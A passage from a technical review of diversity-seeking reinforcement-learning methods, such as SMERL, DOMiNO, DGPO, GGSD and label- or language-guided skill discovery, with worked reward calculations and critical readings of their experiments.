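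Suppose a policy has eight codes, a win is worth 1, and the discriminator gives a reward at every step. If w is the weight per step times the number of steps in a match, the total diversity reward is w times the average information about the code. That information is log 8, or 2.08 nats, if all eight codes are recognisable, and log 4, or 1.39 nats, if they form four indistinguishable pairs.

| How the codes play | Matches won | Total reward, w = 1 | Total reward, w = 0.8 |
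|---|---|---|---|
| Eight distinct styles | 10% | 2.08 + 0.10 = 2.18 | 1.66 + 0.10 = 1.76 |
| Styles that look alike in pairs | 70% | 1.39 + 0.70 = 2.09 | 1.11 + 0.70 = 1.81 |

With w = 1, training favours the policy that loses nine matches out of ten. Being fully distinct adds 0.693w to the reward but reduces the reward from wins by 0.60, so training stops favouring that policy when w falls below 0.60/0.693, or about 0.87.

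The length of a match matters as much as the weight. With a weight of 0.002 per step, w is 0.8 in a 400-step match and 1.0 in a 500-step match, so the same setting favours winning in the shorter match and losing in the longer one. The effect of MEP's weight α also depends on match length.

### SMERL: no bonus below a threshold

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, pay the diversity reward only when the policy does nearly as well as the best known policy. Their method, structured maximum entropy reinforcement learning (SMERL), aims to

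maximise I(τ;z), subject to R(π_z) ≥ R* − ε for every code z,

where τ is the trajectory, R(π_z) is the return (the total task reward in an episode) under code z, R* is the best possible return, and ε is the permitted shortfall. In practice the policy trains on the reward

r + α · 1[R ≥ R* − ε] · (log q(z|s) − log p(z)).

Here r is the task reward, and the term 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

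In the example, suppose that the best policy wins 75% of its matches and ε is a tenth of that, so the threshold is 67.5%. The eight losing styles then earn only 0.10, whatever the weight, while the styles that look alike in pairs keep their 2.09. Eight distinct styles that each win 68% would earn more, at 2.76. Training can therefore lower each code's win rate by up to 7.5 percentage points to make the styles more distinct, and a large weight favors giving up most of that margin.

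SMERL's algorithm checks the return of the episode just played, not the code's average. This makes little difference for a robot whose returns vary little, but in a game that a team either wins or loses, the algorithm gives the bonus after every win and withholds it after every loss. If the codes are equally recognisable in wins and losses, the 10% styles average a reward of 0.31 and the 70% styles 1.67, so training still favours winning. But the 67.5% threshold no longer applies. Eight distinct styles that win only 50% would earn a higher average reward than the 70% styles once w exceeds about 2.9. To enforce the threshold, a designer would have to average each code's results over many matches.

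### SMERL when the environment changes

Kumar and colleagues wanted robots that could cope with changes they had not been trained for. Suppose something blocks the usual path, and the best remaining path had a return within ε of the best in the original environment. If the codes cover every policy within ε of the best return in training, one of them will be the best policy after any change of this kind.

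The proof requires at least one code for each near-optimal deterministic policy. Ten independent choices between two equally good moves produce 1,024 such policies. The experiments used only five or six codes, so they tested a much looser version of the idea.

The researchers trained a half-cheetah to reach a goal, and a two-legged walker and a hopper to run at a set speed. They then put an obstacle in the way, pushed on a joint for a few steps, or switched off some motors for a while. Each method could try each of its five codes once and keep the best. Over three training runs, SMERL coped as well as or better than ordinary training with one policy or five. Adding the two rewards without a threshold gave less consistent results, although it did better than SMERL when the walker's motors failed. All the methods failed on most tasks when the disturbance was large.

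The table shows the half-cheetah's returns under each code in one training run, for pushes of different strengths. A return closer to zero is better.

| Force | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 | Code 4 | Code 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86.3 | −87.2 | −133.1 | −77.0 | −72.3 |
| 300 | −222.7 | −357.0 | −397.9 | −1238.7 | −424.1 |
| 500 | −868.9 | −528.3 | −283.7 | −1196.3 | −669.5 |
| 700 | −1046.6 | −951.5 | −769.7 | −1758.8 | −913.9 |

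Code 5 was best without a push, code 1 with a force of 300, and code 3 with 500 or 700, so having several codes to choose from helped. With obstacles, however, code 5 was best at every height, so SMERL's advantage in that test cannot have come from switching codes.

To estimate R*, Kumar and colleagues trained an ordinary agent once on each task. They set ε to a tenth of that agent's return and α, the weight on the diversity bonus, to 10. When they added the task and diversity rewards without a threshold, a weight of 0.5 worked best. SMERL can probably use a weight 20 times as large because the bonus disappears as soon as the return drops below the threshold. They chose these settings on the half-cheetah with an obstacle of height 0.2, which was also one of the test conditions.

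### DOMiNO: a fixed share of the best return

SMERL switches its bonus on and off, and the designer still has to choose α. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, adjust the balance during training instead. DOMiNO stands for Diversity Optimization Maintaining Near Optimality. Its policies share one network with a code as input, and training aims to

maximise ½ Σᵢ minⱼ ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖², subject to vᵢ ≥ αv* for every policy i.

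Here vᵢ is policy i's average task reward, v* is the best possible value, and α is now a share, such as 0.9. The vector ψᵢ is the average of the features that the policy encounters, which for a robot are the positions and velocities of its joints. Each policy tries to move its average away from that of its nearest neighbour j, and earns

φ(s) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

for visiting a state with features φ(s).

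If the only feature is the height of the left foot, and it averages 30 cm under one policy and 10 cm under another, DOMiNO gives the first policy a reward of 0.2 times the foot's height in metres. The first policy gains by raising the foot further, while the second gains by lowering it. Unlike a discriminator's reward, this one keeps growing as the averages move apart. However, policies that behave differently can have the same averages. Two guards who circle a building in opposite directions at a steady speed have the same average position and velocity, so DOMiNO would count them as identical if those were its only features.

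To enforce the constraint, DOMiNO gives each policy a Lagrange multiplier μ, a weight that training adjusts. The policy trains on the diversity reward plus μ times the task reward, and μ rises when the policy's value is below αv* and falls when it is above. In the earlier example, μ would rise for the styles that win 10% until losing no longer gave them a higher total reward. The first policy trains on the task reward alone, and DOMiNO uses its current value as the estimate of v*.

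A second version of the diversity reward lets the designer choose how far apart the policies should be. It multiplies the reward by 1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³, where ℓ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and ℓ₀ is the target distance. The factor is 0.875 at half the target distance, zero at the target, and negative beyond it, which pulls the policies back together.

### What the fixed share bought

With α = 0.9, ten policies for a simulated walker learned different ways to stand: on both legs, on either leg, with the other leg lifted forwards or backwards, with the legs apart, and stamping. Policies with the same α earned about the same task reward whether the set was small or large, and a lower α produced more diversity. Training therefore tends to give up as much reward as α allows in exchange for diversity.

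Zahavy and colleagues also tried a fixed weighted sum of the same two rewards. As they changed the weight, the policies jumped from being diverse but earning no task reward to earning task reward without being diverse, with little in between. The football team that could attack on either wing had the same problem. SMERL's threshold sometimes matched DOMiNO's results, but only with the right weight, and the best weight for ten policies produced no diversity in sets of other sizes. This comparison used DOMiNO's distance reward throughout, so it tests SMERL's threshold rather than its discriminator.

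To test robustness, the researchers changed the walker's body or environment in five ways. They ran each of the ten policies ten times in the changed conditions, kept the best one, and ran it 40 more times. Over 20 training runs, DOMiNO matched a single ordinary policy when the change was small and earned 1.5 to 2.0 times as much reward when it was large. The benefit depends on having 100 trials to find which policy still works.

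### DGPO: two constraints in turn

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *DGPO*, return to a discriminator and a policy with a strategy code, and set a minimum for diversity as well as for the task reward. Diversity-guided policy optimization (DGPO) replaces mutual information with the distance between each code and the code most like it:

DIV = average over z of min_{z′≠z} KL( ρ(s|z) ‖ ρ(s|z′) ),

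where ρ(s|z) is the distribution of states under code z. The reward built from this measure is

r_in = min_{z′≠z} log [ q(z|s) / (q(z|s) + q(z′|s)) ].

The DGPO reward is zero when the discriminator assigns all probability to the correct code, and −0.693 when another code is equally likely. In the example with eight codes, styles that look alike in pairs get two thirds of the maximum mutual-information reward, but under DGPO they get −0.693 per step, the same as if all eight codes were indistinguishable.

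The reward at each step depends on whether diversity and return have reached their thresholds. While DIV is below a minimum δ, the codes are too similar and training increases diversity. Training then improves the return until the return reaches a target. After that, it increases diversity again while keeping the return at the target.

| Diversity at least δ? | Return at target? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
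| No | No | r_in |
| Yes | No | Task reward |
| No | Yes | 2 r_in |
| Yes | Yes | Task reward + r_in |

Eight distinct styles that lose would receive only the task reward, so they would have to start winning. Winning styles that look alike in pairs would receive only the diversity reward until they separated. Because r_in is never positive, a policy that trains on it alone could increase its total reward by ending a match early, as it could under Any-Play's formula.

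The order of the two aims matters in a simple test with one agent and four landmarks, where reaching any landmark solves the task. Over five training runs, DGPO found all four solutions, adding DIAYN's reward to the task reward found two, and SMERL found one. SMERL rewards diversity under a code only after the policy has learned to reach a landmark with that code. If every code leads to the same landmark, a policy that starts to change course under one code loses the diversity bonus before it learns to reach another landmark. RSPO, which trains policies one after another, also found all four solutions but took 1.7 times as long as DGPO. In a task with three agents, three landmarks and two optimal solutions, it took 15 times as long.

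Chen and colleagues then used three codes on the three-agent task, which has only two best solutions. When they replaced DGPO's measure with mutual information, two codes produced the same solution and the third produced the other. Mutual information is still 0.637 nats, 58% of the maximum of log 3, which can be enough to satisfy a constraint on the average. When they removed the minimum for diversity, training found only one solution.

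In larger games, the differences between codes varied in importance. In a StarCraft battle between two groups of three soldiers, the policy attacked head-on under one code. Under two others it alternated between shooting and retreating, drifting upwards with one and downwards with the other. Attacking head-on is a different tactic from shooting and retreating, but drifting in a different direction may not be. In the table-tennis game Pong, one code made the policy rest the paddle at the bottom of the screen until the ball came near, and the other made it rest the paddle at the top. That difference may not change how the player wins.

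### A varied team of chess players

Several good policies can do better than one when the environment changes, or when a problem is so hard that the best single player has blind spots. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested the second case in *Diversifying AI* with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. They turned it into a team of ten players in one network, with the player's number as the strategy code. The team trained on the same number of games as an ordinary AlphaZero.

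Nine of the players received DOMiNO's second diversity reward, based on which squares their pieces occupied on average and on their right to castle. Player 0 trained only to win. Training used a fixed weighted sum of the rewards for winning and diversity, with no minimum win rate, and the target distance limited the diversity reward.

The players developed different habits. Player 3, for instance, castled later than the others and sometimes on the queen's side. In 3,233 standard opening positions, the team proposed an average of 2.45 different moves per position when each player searched 400 continuations, the number used in training. With 100,000 continuations, the average fell to 1.65. Stronger play may leave less room for variety. Zahavy and colleagues also suggest that the diversity may be tuned to the amount of search used in training.

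On each puzzle, all ten players search for a move, and a rule based on their own evaluations picks one player. The table shows how many more puzzles, in per cent, the team solved than player 0 alone. The small version had five players and less training.

| Puzzle set | Full version | Small version |
|---|---|---|
| STS, about 1,000 puzzles | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Challenge, 15 puzzles | 0 | 2.22 |
| Penrose, 53 puzzles | −0.61 | 2.94 |
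| Hard Talkchess, 200 puzzles | 9.16 | 11.06 |
| Lichess, about 500 puzzles | 1.67 | 7.34 |

The full version's gains are mostly small, except on the Hard Talkchess set, and they come from a single training run. In all five sets, the team missed some puzzles that at least one of its players had solved, because the rule picked a different player.

The extra search doesn't explain the whole benefit. On the Lichess puzzles, the varied team solved more than player 0 did by searching the same position several times, at every team size and every amount of search. Separately trained copies of ordinary AlphaZero also solved more puzzles together than alone, but each copy needs its own full training.

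In matches against ordinary AlphaZero, player 0 scored 54.25%, an advantage of about 30 points on chess's Elo rating scale. Player 0 had received no diversity reward, so its advantage probably came from practice against more varied opponents. Choosing a different player for each opening raised the score to 57.18%, or 50 Elo points. The games began from 74 positions that gave one side a large advantage, to avoid too many draws.

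The 50-point figure relies on more knowledge than the puzzle results do. For each game, the researchers picked the player that had scored best against the same opponent in up to 499 other games from the same position. This is like a team preparing for one opponent, rather than a player recognising the right style at the board. No single player could have replaced the team, because even player 0, the best overall, was not the best in any one opening.

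### Different roles in one winning strategy

Diversity can also raise the win rate when the task requires players to do different things at the same time. *R3DM* (Goel, Omama and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two drones and two burning buildings. If both drones start with similar views and infer the same role, they fly to the same fire.

R3DM infers each agent's role from its past behaviour and rewards roles that lead to different futures. One part of the reward is high when an agent's action probabilities under its role differ from the average over all roles. The other is high when the role helps a model predict what the agent will see next. In StarCraft battles, R3DM's win rates were up to 20% higher than those of earlier methods that learn roles.

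These roles can change during a match, and they divide the work within one strategy rather than offering several strategies to choose from. When winning depends on such a division, the two rewards favour the same behaviour for much of training. Goel and colleagues also warn that rewarding individual behaviour often harms coordination, so the weights on the two rewards still matter.

### What a minimum return cannot do

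Every threshold needs an estimate of the best return. SMERL takes it from an earlier training run, DOMiNO takes it from its first policy, and DGPO uses a target chosen for each task. If the best possible football team wins 75% of its matches but the reference policy wins only 50%, a threshold set at 90% of the reference allows codes that win 45%. If the target is too high, the codes may never reach it, in which case SMERL will never reward diversity.

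A threshold set as a share of the best return also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) points out that DOMiNO's test assumes a positive value. The half-cheetah's best return in the table above was −72.3, and 90% of that is −65.1, so the threshold is higher than the best return. Adding 1,000 points to every episode would leave the task unchanged but move the threshold to about −165 on the original scale.

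Self-play raises a harder problem, because the return depends on an opponent that is also learning. Two copies of the same chess player average 50% against each other, however badly they play. A population could drift into weak but varied chess and still meet a threshold set on its self-play score. The threshold has to use scores against fixed opponents, and a style that beats one set of them may lose to another. DGPO's experiments used opponents built into the games, and Chen and colleagues list self-play as future work.

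Fu and colleagues object that a hard minimum on return may also exclude strategies with very different rewards. SIPO therefore sets a minimum for diversity instead and accepts weaker strategies. A minimum return is better for a team in a competition, which needs every style to win, but a practice partner may be valuable even if it loses often.

Finally, there may be only one way to win. Suppose attacking on the left wins 75% of matches and every other strategy wins less than half. If each code must keep 90% of the best win rate, all eight codes will attack on the left. They can still collect the full discriminator reward by placing the goalkeeper in eight different spots, even though they offer no real choice of strategy.

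## Game-Guided Skill Discovery: codes a person can play with

A minimum win rate is hard to set in self-play because the opponents keep changing. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) train simulated robots in self-play without one, and instead add the discriminator's reward to the game reward with a fixed weight. Unusually, a person then plays as the trained robot by pressing buttons, one for each code. There are only five or six buttons, so each code should do something the person can recognise and use.

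### Two policies with different rewards

Game-Guided Skill Discovery (GGSD) splits the agent into two policies that train together. The high-level policy receives the full state of the game, including the opponent, and picks a code every ten steps. The low-level policy receives that code and the state of the robot's own body, and moves the joints at every step. Ten steps last between a sixth and a third of a second, so the code can change many times during a match.

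The high-level policy trains on the game reward alone, with a small entropy bonus that discourages it from relying on one or two codes. The low-level policy trains on

r_game + λ log q(z|s),

where s is the state of the robot's own body.

In the sumo game, λ is 0.02, so going from chance-level guesses to certain recognition of five codes adds 0.02 × log 5 = 0.032 to the reward per step. Training discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so this adds up to at most 3.2, while a win earns 20 and a loss earns −20. When a match is about to be decided, the low-level policy therefore has little reason to lose just to be recognisable. Like Any-Play's formula, this one leaves out DIAYN's constant −log p(z), which leaves the recognition rewards negative. Losing early would avoid some of these negative rewards, but the penalty for losing is far larger.

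The opponents are saved versions of the agent. In the sumo game, the newest version plays 60% of the matches and older versions share the rest, so the agent can't succeed by exploiting the habits of a single opponent.

### Why the discriminator receives only the robot's body

DIAYN draws its codes at random, so only the robot's behaviour can reveal them. In GGSD, the high-level policy chooses the code to suit the situation, so the situation can reveal the code too.

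Suppose the opponent is on the left half the time and on the right the other half. The high-level policy picks code A 90% of the time when the opponent is on the left, and code B 90% of the time when it is on the right. A discriminator that received the opponent's position would gain 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats of information about the code, even if the robot moved identically under both codes. Rho and colleagues therefore give the discriminator only measurements of the robot's own body, such as its joint angles, speed and heading.

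The low-level policy doesn't receive the opponent's position either, so a code can make the robot turn left but can't make it turn towards the opponent. The high-level policy, or the person who replaces it, has to work out which way to turn.

The restriction doesn't completely remove the problem. If the high-level policy picked the same code whenever the robot was leaning back, the robot's posture would identify the code regardless of how the low-level policy responded to that code.

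### Four games

| Game | Robot | Codes | Main way to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntSumo | Four-legged ant | 5 | Push the opponent out of the arena |
| AntFencing | Four-legged ant | 5 | Touch the opponent's torso with a front leg |
| FrankaAirHockey | Robot arm | 5 | Score two goals first |
| G1Boxing | Humanoid | 6 | Do more damage with punches to the head and torso |

Rho and colleagues present game rules as a light form of guidance that takes only a few lines of code, but their rewards contain more than the rules. The ants also receive a reward for approaching the opponent and, in sumo, for pushing it towards the edge. The boxing reward has separate terms for facing the opponent, closing the distance and avoiding extreme joint positions. Some of the resulting behaviour therefore reflects the designers' preferences as well as what wins.

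To measure progress, the researchers matched the final agents with their own earlier checkpoints and played 1,000 games per pairing in each of three training runs. The final agents had high win rates against early checkpoints, but won less and drew more against later ones. In boxing, the final agent won more than 80% of its games against every earlier checkpoint.

Wins and draws together stayed above 50% against every checkpoint. This is easy to achieve against the latest checkpoints, since any policy would do so against a copy of itself. The policy had also trained against the earlier checkpoints.

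In a more independent test, four people each played five games of AntSumo against the final agent. Together they won two of the 20 games. If we treat the games as independent, that result is compatible with a true human win rate from about 1% to 32%. The agent can change its code six times a second, which may explain part of its advantage.

### One code, several meanings

The ants learned codes for turning, moving and pushing. The humanoid learned to walk, punch and raise its arms in a guard. Different training runs produced different sets of codes, but behaviours that matter for winning, such as moving and striking, kept reappearing.

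In air hockey, each code moves the arm to one region of the table and holds it there. When the code changes, the arm sweeps quickly to another region and hits the puck. Hitting the puck therefore requires two codes in sequence, which Rho and colleagues call a combo.

The order of the codes also matters in boxing, because each code's effect depends on the posture the previous one produced. When code 2 follows code 5, the humanoid leans back, which helps it evade or absorb a punch. When code 5 follows code 2, it throws its weight forward into a strong punch.

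The discriminator's reward does not prevent this. Suppose code 1 made a robot step left when upright and right when leaning back, while code 2 did the opposite. The robot's state shows both its posture and direction, so the discriminator could identify the code every time. The policy would earn the full reward even though neither code had a fixed meaning.

Rho and colleagues see an advantage in letting a code do different things in different situations, because a few buttons can then produce many behaviours. They suggest that a code needs a predictable meaning only within each of a small number of situations, such as standing or leaning back. They warn that people would find the controls hard to understand if there were too many such situations, but they do not measure how many their agents have.

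### Scoring diversity from descriptions of videos

*Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) used distances between written descriptions as a training signal. The GGSD researchers adapted this measure to score how much the codes differ in meaning, but used it only for evaluation, to compare GGSD with other methods.

1. The robot runs each code on its own for five seconds from a standard starting position, and the program records a video.
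2. Gemini-3.6-Flash, a vision-language model, describes the video in words. If it finds no clear purpose in the movement, it answers "no semantic meaning".
3. A second model turns each description into a vector e.
4. The score is the average of 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of codes. Any pair that includes a video without semantic meaning counts as zero.

The other methods were DIAYN, METRA and DADS, a relative of DIAYN that rewards codes with predictable effects. None of them trained on the games. Over three training runs per method, GGSD scored about twice as high as the best of them on the ant and the humanoid, and 28% higher on the robot arm.

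The zeros can account for much of such a lead. Five codes form ten pairs, so one video labeled as having no semantic meaning sets four distances to zero, and two such videos set seven to zero. If all the other distances were equal, the score would fall by 40% or 70%. The twofold lead could therefore mean that the other methods produced one or two unintelligible codes, while their remaining codes differed as much as GGSD's. Rho and colleagues do not report how many videos received this label.

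Like Lintunen's Vendi Score, this score also depends on which differences the designer chooses to compare, in this case through the prompts. The robot arm prompt is about which region of the table the arm moves over, and region is what distinguishes GGSD's hockey codes. The score also doesn't measure combos, because each video shows only one code.

Vision-language models can also miss differences that a player would notice. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NextMotionQA*, tested twelve of them on human movement and found that all were weak on the direction of travel. When they used such models to judge generated movements, agreement with human experts was good on broad criteria but poor on details of individual body parts. Cohen's kappa was 0.70 for the former and 0.10 for the latter, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

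*Which Way Did It Move?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simple videos of one object moving left, right, up or down. Most models did little better than the 25% expected from guessing, though Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older relative of the model that scored GGSD, reached 53.5%. In one open model, a simple classifier could read the direction from the internal signals about 95% of the time, but the model's own answers were right only 27.6% of the time, so the information was present but was lost before the model answered.

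One of GGSD's published descriptions is "The robot is rotating in place." If a second code turned the ant the other way and received the same description, the automated score would treat the two as identical, although a player needs both. The score is therefore better evidence that the codes produce purposeful-looking behavior than that they cover the differences a player cares about.

### People at the controls

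In the more direct test, people controlled the robots in tasks that were not part of training. They used the sumo codes to steer the ant through a maze and make it push a cube, and the boxing codes to walk the humanoid through another maze. They watched from above and chose codes in real time, after reading a few tips and practising for at most five minutes. The low-level policies received no further training, even though the tests ran in a different physics simulator.

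Five people attempted each task five times, and the average success rate was at least 84% (21 of 25 attempts) on every task. Two of the participants helped write the paper and presumably knew the codes well. With so few people, their results could raise the average noticeably.

Nobody steered a robot with codes from DIAYN, DADS or METRA, so the trials show that people can use GGSD's codes but not that the game is needed to make codes usable. The maze also required little beyond walking and turning. Rho and colleagues acknowledge that a robot learns only the skills its game requires, and is unlikely, for example, to learn to handle objects with its fingers from boxing.

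### Does mutual information create behaviours or assign them?

Rho and colleagues explain their results by arguing that the game reward determines which behaviours arise and the mutual-information reward mainly assigns them to codes. Once the discriminator can distinguish the codes, the mutual-information reward does not favour a punch over a twitch. Without this reward, self-play could still produce good boxers, but punching and guarding might not be assigned to separate codes.

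Game-Guided Skill Discovery applies the same division to earlier methods. DIAYN gets its behaviours from random exploration, and other systems get theirs from recordings of human movement or from a task reward.

Training GGSD without the mutual-information term would test whether the term keeps the codes from merging and whether it makes the agents win more or less often. Neither the main paper nor its appendices include this ablation or report win rates for different values of λ, so both effects are unknown.

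In *ASE*, which studies a related system, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated sword fighter to imitate recorded movements, with and without a mutual-information reward. For each of five tasks, they then trained a separate high-level policy to choose codes. The table compares the average returns, on a scale from 0 to 1, with those of ordinary policies trained from scratch on each task.

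| Task | Codes without the information reward | Codes with it | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a point with the sword | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Move at a set speed | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Walk in one direction while facing another | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Go to a location | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Knock over a target | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The information reward made the codes much more useful as controls. It also seems to have increased the variety of the fighter's movements, not just assigned behaviours to codes, because the movements became less varied without it. When the researchers removed a second diversity term as well, a large share of the movements matched a single recording of someone standing idle. Policies trained from scratch scored higher on four of the five tasks than policies that controlled the fighter through the natural-looking codes, but often did so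 by moving unnaturally.

*Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (Xie, Bharadhwaj and colleagues, 2020) is a closer comparison because its agent, like GGSD's, has two levels and trains the low-level policy on the task itself. That policy also received a mutual-information reward. Without this reward, a four-legged robot was slower to learn to get up and walk. Xie and colleagues suspect that the low-level policy then partly ignored its codes. They tested removing the reward on one task with three training runs, and the robot had no opponent.

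### Motor skills and team strategies

A GGSD code selects what one body does for a fraction of a second. A strategy, such as circling the opponent until it loses its balance, is a sequence of codes chosen by the high-level policy. That policy has no strategy code, and its entropy bonus rewards varied choices of codes without rewarding distinct strategies, so an agent with six clearly different codes could still win every match in the same way.

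In a team game, similar codes can more closely resemble player roles. *Hierarchical Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Skill Discovery* (Yang, Borovikov and Zha, 2019) used the same kind of two-level design in a simplified sport with three players a side. Each player picked a code every ten steps, and the discriminator's only input was that player's own trajectory and game information such as who had the ball. Training began with the team reward alone. The weight on the discriminator's reward then rose in small steps whenever the team was winning more than 70% of its test matches, up to a maximum of 40%.

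With four codes, one produced the most shots and another focused on defending and winning the ball back. Players sometimes chose complementary codes, with one staying in defence while the other two attacked. When Yang and colleagues removed the team reward from the low-level policies, the team won less often, which supports the idea that the discriminator alone is not enough to make the codes useful.

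The final teams with codes won 46% of their matches with their usual teammates, compared with 55% for QMIX, which has no codes. When scripted players replaced two of the three teammates, the team with codes won 52% and QMIX won 45%. The two methods differ in their whole structure, so neither gap shows the effect of the discriminator's reward alone.

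## Giving codes an intended meaning with labels, language and demonstrations

A diversity reward for six codes only requires six recognisable behaviours, and none of them has to be "defend". Game rules make useful behaviours more likely, but they don't determine which code produces which behaviour. A designer who wants a particular code to produce a particular strategy has to add that information during or after training.

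### Why distinct codes can miss the intended meaning

Suppose a football team has eight equally likely codes, and code 3 should mean "defend". If the team swaps its play under codes 3 and 5, the mutual information stays the same, because it doesn't depend on how the styles are numbered. A discriminator can learn the new numbering as easily as the old one. The average task reward also stays the same, because the team still plays each style equally often. Eight distinct styles can be numbered in 40,320 ways, all with the same total reward. If exactly one style is defensive, only one in eight of those numberings puts it under code 3.

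METRA's codes are directions, and its rewards also don't determine what each code means. Rotating the map φ and the policy's response to the codes together leaves the rewards unchanged, so a code that points north won't necessarily send the robot north.

The objective doesn't guarantee a defensive style. Eight kinds of attack earn the same diversity reward as seven attacks and one defence. The task reward favours whichever set wins more often, which may be the one without a defence.

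| What the team does | Are the codes recognisable? | Does any code defend? | Does code 3 defend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight kinds of attack | Yes | No | No |
| Seven attacks, and defends under code 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seven attacks, and defends under code 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Mutual information can be higher when the codes match their intended meanings less well. With two codes meant as "attack" and "defend", a team that always does the opposite of its code earns the maximum 0.693 nats, while a team that follows its code in 80% of matches earns only 0.193 nats.

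One way to fix which code means which strategy is to replace the discriminator, which adapts to whatever the team does, with a classifier trained on labelled matches and then frozen. Suppose there are two equally likely codes and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 90%. Defending under the "defend" code then gets a reward of log 0.9 − log 0.5 = 0.588, while attacking under it gets −1.609, so swapping the codes lowers the reward. Some of the methods below use a fixed reference like this. Others only narrow down the behaviours that count, making a wanted strategy more likely to appear but leaving the codes interchangeable.

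### Differences that matter for a task

In *Learning Skills Diverse in Value-Relevant Features*, Smith, Luketina and colleagues give the example of a cooking robot that sees its kitchen through a camera. It could learn recognisable but useless skills, such as knocking all the spices off the shelf without adding any to the dish. The designer would prefer skills that differ in how spicy or hot the food is, but can't simply pick spiciness out of the pixels and give it to the discriminator.

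DIVRS learns suitable features from a few source tasks, such as preparing several sample dishes. A network learns to predict future reward on each task, and a smaller network compresses the features that those predictions share. DIVRS then freezes the compressed features and uses them as the discriminator's only input. Spices on the floor therefore help to identify a skill only if they affect the predicted reward.

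In the main test, a simulated ant learned 16 skills after three source tasks of reaching a fixed location. The researchers then chose ten new locations and used the best of the 16 skills for each. DIVRS scored 0.95 on average, where 1 means always reaching the goal. DIAYN scored 0.36 when its discriminator received the full state and 0.97 when it received only the ant's position.

The learned features therefore worked about as well as a feature an expert chose, although the source tasks closely resembled the test. Smith and colleagues advise against DIVRS when the designer knows which features matter and can specify them. The researchers found the right skill by trying all 16, and the test measured whether at least one skill was useful, not whether a given code had a given meaning.

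### Strategies taken from human games

DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019), which played StarCraft II at grandmaster level, used codes that had a meaning before training began. Each code summarised the strategy from a recorded human game. It included the build order (the order in which the player constructed the first units and buildings) and statistics on what the player produced over the whole game. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players with these codes as an extra input. During reinforcement learning, it could earn additional reward for following the code it received.

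For the build order, this reward depends on the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into another. If the code lists a barracks, a factory and a starport, and the program builds only a barracks and a starport, the distance is 1. The reward measures agreement with the intended strategy, so swapping two codes would lower it. But two players can follow the same build order and use very different tactics. This approach also needs a large collection of human games and a summary that captures what the designer cares about.

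### Labels from a person

When no such summary exists, a person can label the behaviour instead. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) have a person watch short clips during training and label each one with a category, such as "running", or as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels.

In their method, semantically relevant skill discovery (SRSD), one part of each code names a category and the rest consists of random numbers. The random numbers allow several ways of running, for instance. The policy trains on

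r = r_exp + r_div + w · r_rel.

The exploration reward r_exp is high when the robot reaches states far from those it has already visited. The diversity reward r_div is high when a contrastive discriminator gives a high score to the match between a movement and its own code. The relevance reward r_rel is the log probability that the label predictor assigns to the category named in the code. Its weight w starts at 0 and rises to 1 as labels are collected. Swapping "running" and "jumping" would lower r_rel, so the named part of the code has a fixed meaning.

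Earlier work by the same researchers asked people which of two clips they preferred. The researchers argue that labels work better than such comparisons when there are many categories. Suppose half of all clips are irrelevant and the rest divide evenly among the categories. Labeling a random clip gives information about some relevant category 50% of the time. By the paper's formula, a comparison is informative about a chosen category only when the first clip shows that category and the second doesn't, which happens 11% of the time with four categories and 3% with sixteen.

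The first experiment used a point moving around a circular room divided into 2 to 16 sectors, where each category was a sector to travel to. To test whether skills matched the intended behaviour, Hussonnois and colleagues sampled 1,000 skills and measured how many were relevant and how much of its sector each category's skills covered. SRSD's skills covered all the sectors fairly evenly, while the preference-based method deteriorated markedly from four sectors onwards.

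SRSD also trained four simulated robots, using 1,400 labels. After further training on particular tasks, it was significantly more likely to score higher than each comparison method. But the labels came from a program that used the rewards of the same tasks, so SRSD had information about those tasks that the unsupervised methods lacked. The preference method also had such information, and SRSD's lead over it was less clear before the further training.

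Only one experiment, with four sectors in the circular room, used human labels. The paper's authors gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes, and the resulting skills looked similar to those learned from simulated labels. The human and simulated labels disagreed 30% of the time, partly because the human labelers often accepted a path that ended just outside the target sector. In separate tests on the robots with simulated labels, getting 10% of the labels wrong did little harm, but getting more than 50% wrong seriously reduced performance before further training.

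The policy could also learn movements that the label predictor wrongly classifies as running. New labels can correct such mistakes. The robot experiments, however, used 140 labels every 20,000 steps, so the labelling budget would run out after about 200,000 of the 2 million training steps. Any mistakes that emerged later would go uncorrected.

### Descriptions in words

*Language Guided Skill Discovery* uses a language model to decide which differences count. GPT-4 Turbo receives the robot's state as text, along with the designer's instructions, and writes a short description. The distance d between two states is how far their descriptions differ, by the same cosine measure that GGSD's evaluation uses. Training then uses METRA's reward with a different constraint:

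‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ d(s, s′) whenever s and s′ are one step apart.

A movement that leaves the description unchanged has a distance of zero and earns nothing.

To keep an ant in the northern half of a plane, for example, the instructions are to give its coordinates when it is in the north and one fixed sentence when it is in the south, so the ant gains nothing by moving around in the south. In tests with all four compass directions, 150 random codes mostly kept the ant in the intended half. A robot arm also pushed an object into the intended half of a table, but its skills didn't cover that half completely.

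In a separate test without a preferred direction, the arm moved the object 0.5 metres on average, five times as far as with the next best method. The instructions specified the distance between hand and object until the object moved, and the object's position after that. The comparison methods received the full state without such guidance.

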